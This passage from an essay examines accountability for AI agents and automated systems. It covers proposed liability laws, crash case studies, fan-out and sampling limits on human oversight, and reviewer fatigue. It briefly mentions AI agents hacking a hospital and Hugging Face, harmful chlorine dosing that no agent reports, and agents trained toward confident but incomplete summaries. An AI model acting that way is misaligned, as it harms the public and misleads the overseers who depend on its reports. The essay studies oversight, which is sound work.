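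Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". As MeriTalk summarises them, the two rules apply to operators and developers, which are usually companies, and neither makes a chief executive guilty because of her position. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, by contrast, the nominee can be guilty of an offence because her company has committed one. To convict an American executive, prosecutors would presumably have to show what she herself knew and did. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes an October panel where participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful.

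The bill also would not designate anyone in advance, so an executive might first learn that she is personally responsible when she is indicted. Hawley predicted that companies facing liability would pay more attention to how they train their agents. That is plausible, but for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell give, it depends on whether the people who train them have anything to lose.

Some states have sued without waiting for Congress to act. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. Blycha and colleagues think California's case will test whether the company's safeguards were adequate,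 so a court may have to consider what a reasonable safeguard is before Congress does.

The bill had not passed by early December 2026, and if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next Congress will have Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. This improves the bill's chances, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

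### The White House accord

Two days before the senators' announcement, top AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of advanced models. The accord is voluntary and relies on each company's internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding AI safety bills.

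Suppose an internal team discovers that an agent under test can reach the open internet. The team tells the auditor, the auditor tells the committee, and the committee decides what to do. If they are all conscientious, this may work better than relying on one manager, because an outside auditor has less reason to believe the company's account. But if the committee does nothing and the agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital has nobody to question under the accord. A committee also brings back the problem of many hands, since each member can say that the others were content.

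The White House described the accord as "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. He is right about the accord itself, but a company that publicly promised an outside auditor and never hired one might still have trouble with the FTC, which can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC was already investigating the industry, and in October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The government has since put one person, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force that is due to assess the risks and opportunities of AI by about the end of January 2027.

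The four questions give short answers for most of these rules:

| Rule | Who | For what | With what power | Over how many machines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Competent people whom the deployer picks, mostly unnamed | Overseeing a high-risk system in use | Can override and halt it | No maximum | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
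| Singapore's framework for agents | People whom the organisation picks, at several levels | Whatever the organisation assigns | Can refuse an action at chosen points | No maximum | Voluntary |
| China's algorithm filing | The provider, and reportedly a person responsible for algorithm security | The algorithm's security | None in the filing rule | No maximum | In force since 2022 |
| Australia's policy for its agencies | Accountable officials, whose names a central agency holds | Carrying out the AI policy | Depends on the official's post | All the agency's AI | In force for most federal agencies |
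| New York's RAISE Act | The developer; senior personnel in the 2025 text | Keeping to the safety protocol | Left to the developer | All the models the Act covers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, with nobody designated in advance | Hacking by their agents | None granted | Every agent they run or build | Announced, not passed |
| White House accord | No individual; internal teams, an auditor and a board committee | The company's safety controls | Left to the company | No maximum | Voluntary |

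### Who should choose the person

Where these rules involve a designated person at all, the company or agency chooses that person. Article 26 of the EU Act explicitly leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

There are good reasons to let each organisation choose the overseer. A legislature does not know who understands a particular agent. It might be a ward nurse in a hospital, a risk manager in a bank, or the founder of a start-up. If a statute required the same job title everywhere, many organisations would appoint someone senior who approves everything without checking it. An agent's work can also change quickly. One that drafts emails in March may be paying invoices by June, and by then its overseer should be somebody in finance, a change the company can make in an afternoon.

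But a company can also choose an overseer it considers expendable, such as a junior employee with a title and no authority, who then takes the blame for a system she could not control. Article 26(2) requires the overseer to have authority, but the company need not tell the regulator who the overseer is before an accident. If its records are poor, it could claim afterwards that the overseer had been somebody else.

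Contracts make this worse. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The customer then assigns that responsibility to an employee, the person who knows least about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues think that AI agents widen the knowledge gaps between the people who build models, turn them into products and use them. A contract cannot cancel a provider's duties to a regulator under Article 14, but it may determine who pays for the AI's mistakes.

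A company could still choose who oversees each agent, but it would have to record that person's name, start date and powers before the agent starts work, and show the record to a regulator on request. This would stop the company from changing its account later. North American electricity companies already keep a similar record, a page or two long, for the manager in charge of cyber security. A record like this would not make the overseer competent, but she could show it to a colleague who refuses to let her stop the agent.

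Some agents would be missing from the record. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now use agents they never approved, often without their directors' knowledge. Nobody has chosen an overseer for these agents. The directors may still be responsible, because company law in several countries requires them to inform themselves about the business, and Blycha and colleagues argue that they should have foreseen harm from an unapproved agent. A concerned director at the utility could start by asking for the list of agents that the operations manager had to demand.

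## Blame without control

After an accident, people look first at whoever was closest to the machine, so blame can fall on someone who had no control over it, even if no company planned this. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

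An operator is a moral crumple zone only if they had limited control over what the system did. An engineer who goes to prison for sabotaging a pump is not one. The term is broader than scapegoating, since nobody has to intend for the operator to take the blame.

### Air France Flight 447

In 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot cannot work without an airspeed reading, so it disconnected. The flight computers also stopped overriding commands that would stall the aircraft, which they normally do.

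An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. One of the junior pilots raised it instead. Another tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

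French investigators described a combination of causes, including the cockpit's warnings and the crew's training and reactions. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN explained that they had not known how to react, and mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes. This aircraft still had the old tubes.

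The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to correct it. But she thinks automation made the mistake more likely, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. The rules for certifying autopilots then made it look as if only the crew had failed. Those rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even if the handover goes wrong.

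The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Elish's other main case, had worse information. During the 1979 accident, they had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off pumps they should have left running. A presidential commission criticised the management and the control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

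Elish relies heavily on press coverage of these two accidents, and her claims concern public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. The utility's night supervisor, whose display showed a normal chlorine level, might escape blame for the same reason, but only if somebody checks the display before newspapers name her.

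### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never identified her as crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to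 account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second when hard braking was needed, partly to avoid stopping for false alarms and partly to let the driver take control. By then, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe.

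The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation that repeated the scene with a dummy also found that the standard car would have missed her or slowed considerably.

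The safety driver streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of it. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's failings, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

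Uber's failings were serious. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. When it did, it found people on their phones, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them. It never caught this driver, who had completed the route 73 times with the software in control and received a performance award a few months before the crash. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and get worse at it as the machine improves.

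Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, and none of the people who had decided to remove the second driver or disable the Volvo's automatic braking. Within days of the crash, before the NTSB had published anything about the software, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

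Elish wrote about Tempe before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it still seemed possible that the driver had been looking at the car's own screen. The driver told investigators that she had been, but the screen's data contradicted her account. She could have stopped the car but was watching television, which makes her a less sympathetic example than the pilots of Flight 447. She deserved some blame, but she had no part in the decisions that left Herzberg with no protection except the driver's attention.

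### A jury divides the fault

A criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, whereas a civil jury can divide the fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

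In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and assigned the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the victims. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore meant to punish it rather than compensate the victims.

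The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in November. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It has also pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The family responds that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had a false impression of Autopilot's safety, and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

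The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict against Tesla or cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, Kang (2026) reports a trade association's argument that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

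The association has a point about McGee, since any driver knows not to look for a phone on the floor at 62 mph. But a driver's recklessness does not excuse a manufacturer that encouraged it, and the jury could hold both responsible. No jury had to assign Uber a percentage of the blame in Tempe, although the evidence against the company was arguably stronger there, because Uber employed the driver, wrote the software and had seen other drivers using their phones.

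### Who people blame in experiments

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, legal scholar Joseph Avery tested whether people eligible for jury service blame the human too readily when a machine hands over control. In one set of experiments, participants judged an accident involving a partly automated car. The other set involved a racially biased bail decision that an algorithm had helped make.

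Participants put most of the fault on the human who had taken over from the machine, and less on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. They did so even when the human was so badly placed that she probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. The result was the same whether Avery asked about blame, cause or legal liability. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias".

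Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) used a different design in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, killed a pedestrian. The researchers varied which driver was a human and which was a machine. In some cases only one driver made a mistake, for example when the second driver took over from a main driver who was doing nothing wrong. Participants put more blame on whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine. In other cases the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. When a human and a machine both made mistakes in this way, participants blamed the machine less.

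The Tempe crash was of this last kind, since both the software and the driver failed. The Key Largo crash was too, if the jury was right about Tesla.

It may be reasonable to blame a machine less than a person, because a machine cannot deserve blame. If a careless human partner would have taken half the fault, that half ought to go to the people who built or deployed the machine. Participants in Avery's experiments showed a bias by assigning much of it to the operator instead. Avery also found that participants assigned more fault to whichever party they saw as more capable of acting morally. This may explain the bias, but a correlation cannot prove that it does.

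Neither set of experiments shows what courts do. Participants judge a short description, whereas jurors hear days of evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and have to agree with one another. Some of these differences may reduce the bias. In a final study, Avery found that explaining to people how handoffs go wrong might partly correct it, and a competent lawyer for an injured family would call an expert to explain this. The Miami jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, as the experiments would suggest, but it also punished the company heavily, which the experiments would not suggest.

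Many cases also never reach a trial jury. In Tempe, a prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, a grand jury that normally hears only the prosecution's evidence indicted the driver, and she pleaded guilty. If bias affected the outcome, it did so before an expert witness could have corrected it.

### Editors who went to prison for a living

German newspapers once deliberately created crumple zones, people who took the blame for things they did not control. The Imperial Press Act of 1874 required every newspaper issue to print the name of its responsible editor. If an article broke the criminal law, such as by insulting the Kaiser, the courts had to punish the responsible editor as the offender unless special circumstances ruled this out. Because the law required a named human, prosecutors did not have to find out who had written an unsigned article.

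Newspapers that expected prosecution, especially Social Democratic papers, appointed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor". The German verb *sitzen* means to sit and, colloquially, to be in prison. The sitting editor's name appeared in the paper while somebody else edited it. When a court imposed a prison sentence, the sitting editor served it so that the real editor could keep working.

The newspapers are easy to sympathise with, since the state was imprisoning people for what they printed, but the same trick would work against a better law. The Press Act required a responsible editor to have legal capacity, full civil rights and a home in Germany, and a person can have all three without ever editing a newspaper. The Act did make it an offence for a publisher to knowingly let someone be falsely named as the editor. To prove that, however, a prosecutor had to find out who made the decisions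 in the newspaper's office, which the printed name was supposed to make unnecessary. The name also protected the business, because a publisher could escape a charge of negligence by pointing to the responsible editor.

A water utility could comply with the invented statute in the same way, by promoting a clerk to "Head of Agent Accountability", raising her salary by £5,000 and sending her name to the regulator. She would sign whatever the engineers gave her. If the agents poisoned somebody, the regulator would have her name, appointment date and signature, and the people who chose the single sensor would keep their jobs.

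### Oversight as an excuse

Requiring a human overseer can do harm even if everyone acts in good faith. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overruling it. The policies nevertheless make governments and the public more comfortable with seriously flawed algorithms. An agency can say that a human makes the final decision and so justify using an unreliable algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, even if the human cannot catch the algorithm's errors.

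Arizona required less of companies testing self-driving cars if they put a person in the driver's seat. When Uber began testing there, the state required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. Seventeen days before Herzberg's death, the governor introduced a rule requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to send the state a statement that they met certain conditions. Uber did not have to send one, because its cars had safety drivers. Arizona had no process for verifying these statements, so one from Uber might have changed nothing. Uber's engineers also relied on the safety driver when they decided that the software could wait a second before braking.

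Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Uber would have had difficulty providing that evidence. Under his proposal, an agency could still name a responsible person, since somebody has to present the evidence and answer for it, but naming someone would not count as evidence that people can oversee the algorithm.

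Melanie Fink, a scholar of EU law, has raised the related concern that people who oversee high-risk systems under the EU AI Act could become scapegoats. The Act does not fine them personally. But once a company has shown that it assigned a trained overseer with a stop button, the obvious next question is why the overseer did not press it. The employer may ask this at a disciplinary hearing, where the overseer has fewer protections than in court.

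When the customer controls the cause of an AI's mistakes, the provider has a reasonable case for a contract term that makes the customer "solely responsible" for them. If the utility sets the maximum dose too high, the provider should not have to pay. The term is much less reasonable if the model has a hidden fault that only the provider could have found.

Such terms bind only the people who agree to them. Benavides and Angulo had no contract with Tesla that could have stopped them from suing it, and the households would have no such contract with the utility's supplier. But the utility's own contract with the supplier can shift the cost to the utility. If the utility has promised to reimburse the supplier for such claims, and the households win £3 million from the supplier, the utility pays for the supplier's fault as well as its own. Its finance director will then want to know who was overseeing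 the agent.

A warning to drivers can have a similar effect without any contract. Elish quotes Elon Musk's 2015 announcement of Tesla's Autosteer. Musk said the car was almost at the point where drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but that they must not abdicate responsibility. Drivers kept all the responsibility even though the car took over more of the driving.

### Conditions for naming someone fairly

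The best reply to these criticisms is to name a different person. Most of the people in these cases were operators, who met the machine's failure in its last few seconds. A responsible officer can act months earlier, provided that the appointment meets four conditions:

1. She is senior enough to refuse to put the system into service, and to withdraw it later.
2. She consents to the appointment, knowing what it covers.
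3. Her duties go no further than her authority, her knowledge and the time she has.
4. The company remains liable as well.

Uber had someone who partly fit this description. Its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, but he or she had no experience in safety management and was responsible for the testing that a safety manager might have needed to stop. An officer who met the conditions would have known about the disabled brakes and the 18 drivers on their phones, and would have had to explain why one person per car was enough. This was realistic to expect, because after the crash Uber set up a separate safety department with an experienced head, restored the second driver, kept the Volvo's own braking system on, and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

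None of this would excuse the safety driver for watching television. She had consented to the task by accepting the job and sitting through the training. But people do this task badly, and she had to do it alone and at night. Under the third condition, Uber should not have given it to her on those terms.

Flight 447 is a harder case. The captain had final authority over the flight, and the crew should have known how to recover from a stall, but they had contradictory information and little time. The person to name would be someone at the airline who could ground the aircraft until it had new pitot tubes. European airlines already had to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to fund safe operation and maintenance, but American news reports still concentrated on the pilots. A rule can determine who must answer to a regulator, but it has little influence over news coverage. Such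 a manager might also have reasonably decided to keep the aircraft flying while mechanics worked through the fleet. The conditions would then have produced an explanation without preventing the crash.

The first three conditions do little for McGee, because nobody appointed him. He was a customer who could have braked at any time. The parties dispute whether he was given a true picture of what Autopilot could do. The fourth condition matters most here, and it is being challenged in the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups urge the court not to make carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. According to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026), an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to build safer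 products. Both groups are defending their members' interests, but the lawyers' argument is stronger where an unsafe practice is common to the whole industry. If every carmaker lets drivers look away for too long, a rule that requires only standard features gives none of them a reason to stop.

Consent is the weakest of the four conditions, because sitting editors knew what they were agreeing to and still had no authority. Seniority on paper is not much better, since a company can give anyone a senior title. A regulator could test for authority by visiting without notice and asking the named person to describe the last change she refused, or to switch off one agent while the inspector watches. If she has refused nothing, that may only mean that she works with good engineers, but if she needs someone's permission to switch off the agent, she is in the same position as a sitting editor. The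 law should then penalise the company for the false appointment, and investigators should look for the person whose permission she needed. Keeping the company liable for the harm also removes much of its reason for appointing such a person, because her conviction would not save it money.

For some systems, nobody will meet all four conditions, because different people have the authority and the knowledge. The company can give an engineer more authority or a director more help. If neither is enough, the conditions imply that the company should not use the system, even if it would cause less harm than the people it replaces. That is a real drawback, and a legislature might instead allow the system and compensate its victims, but it should not then pretend that a named person is in control.

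The invented statute fails the first condition, but a legislature could fix that in one sentence. The third condition would be harder to meet because one person has limited time to understand 1,200 agents.

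## One person answering for many machines

If the operations manager spent her whole workday on her 1,200 agents, she could give each one 24 seconds. That is far too little time to check an agent's work, but a single decision about a maximum dose can cover several hundred agents. The number of machines a person can answer for therefore depends on what that responsibility involves.

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can handle *fan-out*. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from *neglect time* and *interaction time*. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below some threshold, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best.

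fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a dosing agent can run for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of a supervisor's help. While it runs, she can help ten other agents for 2 minutes each before returning to the first. Her fan-out is 20/2 + 1, or 11.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead divides activity time by interaction time to estimate how many machines one person can handle. If activity time runs from the start of one visit to the start of the next, it is 22 minutes here, and dividing by the 2-minute interaction time again gives 11.

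A company can raise a supervisor's fan-out by building machines that need less help or displays that let her help them faster. If she needed only one minute per visit, her fan-out would be 21. She can also send one command to a whole group, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) recommends for swarms of robots. Instructing fifty valves at once takes no longer than instructing one, but a mistake in the command reaches all fifty.

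An easier way to raise fan-out is to accept worse performance. Neglect time depends on the performance threshold, which somebody has to choose. If the utility tolerates a larger error in the chlorine dose, each agent can run unattended for longer and one supervisor can cover more of them. A regulator who hears that a supervisor can handle forty agents should ask how bad the water may get before an agent counts as needing help.

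Crandall and colleagues present their formula as an upper bound for identical machines that do not affect one another. For a mixed team, they ask whether each machine can wait long enough for the human to attend to the others. One agent that needs help every five minutes would make the team of eleven too large, however long the other ten could wait. The utility's agents also share pipes, so one agent's pumping can disturb another's pressure readings.

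Even under the formula's generous assumptions, a supervisor who needed 2 minutes per visit could handle 1,200 agents only if she worked around the clock and each agent could run unattended for almost 40 hours. If she worked eight-hour shifts, she could visit 240 agents a day, which would let her check each agent once in a five-day week.

### When several machines need help at once

A fan-out of 11 leaves the supervisor no spare time and works only if the agents need her in strict rotation. Suppose instead that each agent calls at random, on average 20 minutes after its last visit ended, and that visits vary in length but still average 2 minutes. If both times follow an exponential distribution, the usual textbook assumption, about four in five calls arrive while she is busy with another agent. The average wait is then over four minutes, more than twice the length of the average visit. To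 keep it below one minute, she could supervise at most five agents.

Real calls are often worse than randomly timed ones because they have a common cause. If a storm cuts the power to eleven sites, or all eleven have sensors from the same bad batch, the agents may all call in the same minute, and the last one then waits 20 minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that counting waiting time reduced the predicted number of uncrewed aircraft that one operator could supervise by up to 67%, which would cut eleven to fewer than four. Lecture slides from MIT divide this waiting into the time an aircraft spends in a queue, the time the operator needs to solve its problem, and the time she needs to respond to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell found that loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp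 of what is going on, caused most of the delay. Even when the aircraft needed the operator only for exceptions, it reduced capacity by 36%.

Estimates that leave out waiting time can make it look easy for one person to supervise many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports tests in which a robot learning to handle test tubes ran for 1,365 seconds and needed a person for 42 of them. At that rate, ten such robots would keep one person busy 31% of the time, and one person could look after about thirty. On an easier task, ten robots would keep a person busy only 8.5% of the time. But nobody ran ten robots together, and the paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

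Fan-out also doesn't account for mistakes that no machine reports. The agent that overdosed the chlorine did not ask for help, so judging by its behaviour, it could have run unattended for weeks. A company could double its supervisors' apparent fan-out by making its agents ask for help half as often, but this would not make the doses any safer.

### How many machines people supervise

Experiments usually put the number of robots one person can handle at around ten. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, but it found no such plateau in some other tasks. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve.

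Drone supervisors seem to be in the same range. *FleetScape* (2026) gives timings from pilot studies of a mixed-reality display for supervising inspection drones. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these occasions were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds of the supervisor's attention. The rest took 38 seconds if she had to fly the drone by hand, or 51 if she had to replan its route. Those figures imply a fan-out of 9 to 12.

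Robotaxi companies assign more vehicles to each person. Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors has since shut down, said in 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time, so an assistant working continuously could have covered 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise left a margin for simultaneous calls. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Some of those cars would have been parked or charging. Remote assistants also mostly respond to requests for help instead of watching cars drive, so neither ratio shows how many cars a person can monitor.

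Software agents come in much larger groups. OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, involved roughly 1,200 agents, as many as the invented utility has. Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 at once. These figures are not supervision ratios, because they don't include how many people were responsible for the agents, but they show that 1,200 is a plausible number for a thought experiment.

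### Checking what 1,200 agents do

One person already could not approve a proposal from each agent every ten minutes. If the agents are busier and each takes 60 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a dose or opening a valve, the 1,200 agents together take 72,000. A person who checks one action every 30 seconds can check 120 an hour, or 0.17% of them. Checking them all would take 600 people working at once, and about 2,500 employees to cover nights and weekends.

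The utility could instead have her check a random sample. In an eight-hour shift, the agents take 576,000 actions and she checks 960. If a fault affects one action in a thousand, she has about a 62% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.999⁹⁶⁰).

Sampling works much less well for rarer problems:

| Problem | Chance of finding it in one shift |
|---|---|
| A fault in 1 of every 1,000 actions | 62% |
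| The same fault, if she recognises only half the examples she sees | 38% |
| A fault in 1 of every 10,000 actions | 9% |
| A single disastrous act | 0.17% |

If a fault recurs, she has another chance to find it every day. After three shifts, she has a 94% chance of having found the first fault in the table, provided that she recognises it when she sees it. By then the agents, which also run between her shifts, will have repeated it about 4,000 times. Finding a fault this way is acceptable if it wastes a little electricity, but not if it poisons people.

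She has only one chance to catch a disastrous act that happens once. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the utility would have to check 95% of the agents' actions, and to prevent any harm, it would have to do each check before the agent acts.

She can do better by choosing what to check. Suppose a simple program picks out the riskiest 1% of actions, such as large dose increases, and that these include 90% of disastrous acts. If she spends all her time on those 5,760 actions, her chance of finding the single disastrous act rises from 0.17% to 15%. But this works only if the program's criteria for risk are right. It would have missed all of the pumping agent's short bursts, which were harmful only because of their rhythm.

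### What checking does to the person who checks

These calculations assume that the last check of the day is as good as the first. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who have to approve one request after another from an agent develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

If one action in a thousand is faulty, a reviewer who approves 960 actions without reading them will be right about 959 times. She will also finish early, and if her employer judges reviewers by how many actions they approve, she will appear to be the best.

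Mitchell and colleagues also worry that, over years, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. The same may happen to people who oversee AI agents. A supervisor who has not set a chlorine dose by hand since 2026 may struggle to recognise a wrong one in 2031, and a new recruit may never have learned how to set one.

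Poor reviewing could make the agents worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems or to measure how well they work. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that leave out awkward details, giving the next reviewer less information.

This position paper relies on uneven evidence. It cites long-standing research on automation, but also developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early findings about brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this shows how quickly a water supervisor would lose her skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone reading search results only has to judge them, while an agent's overseer has to follow a plan as the agent carries it out. That is a good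 reason to expect a heavier mental load, but it doesn't show how much people can learn to cope with it.

Some of the proposed remedies would be simple to try. The utility could add copies of actions with known errors to those a reviewer checks, without sending the copies to the pumps. If she catches 12 of 20, she probably recognises about 60% of the errors she sees. Her chance of finding a fault that affects one action in a thousand is then about 43%, rather than the 62% it would be if she recognised every error. The test takes ten minutes of her shift and helps the manager estimate how many errors she misses, which a count of approvals can't do.

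Planting errors to test reviewers is a form of surveillance, and a company that collects the results to improve its oversight may end up using them to decide who gets a raise. If the company also times how long reviewers spend on each action, a reviewer who knows this can wait before clicking.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer write down her own decision before she sees the agent's. This makes her think, but if each review takes three minutes instead of 30 seconds, she can check only 20 actions an hour, or one in 3,600. Enforced breaks and rotation also reduce the number of actions one person can check. Reviewers can therefore carefully oversee only a very small share of the agents' individual actions.

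### What the manager can still answer for

The operations manager cannot approve the actions of 1,200 agents or watch them live, and she will have no first-hand knowledge of most of what they do. If the regulator asks why an agent opened a particular valve at 3:14 a.m., she will have to look it up.

She can still explain why the maximum dose is what it is, why the utility allowed an agent to keep learning after its tests, and why it installed 1,200 agents when it had experience with only 50. People made these decisions, which are few enough for one person to understand. If strict moral answerability is right, she may owe the households an account of these decisions even though she did nothing wrong.

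How much she has to understand depends less on the number of agents than on how much they differ. If all 1,200 are copies of six designs with the same limits, she has six designs to learn, but a flaw in one design may affect 200 agents on the same night. The agents can also interact, and 1,200 of them form 719,400 possible pairs, too many to test one by one. The agents in most pairs will never affect each other, but somebody has to work out which ones share a main.

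Companies already hold one person responsible for far more than that person can see. John Park was responsible for a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and hardly anyone thinks a chief executive should watch every cashier. If that is acceptable, being responsible for 1,200 agents may seem modest.

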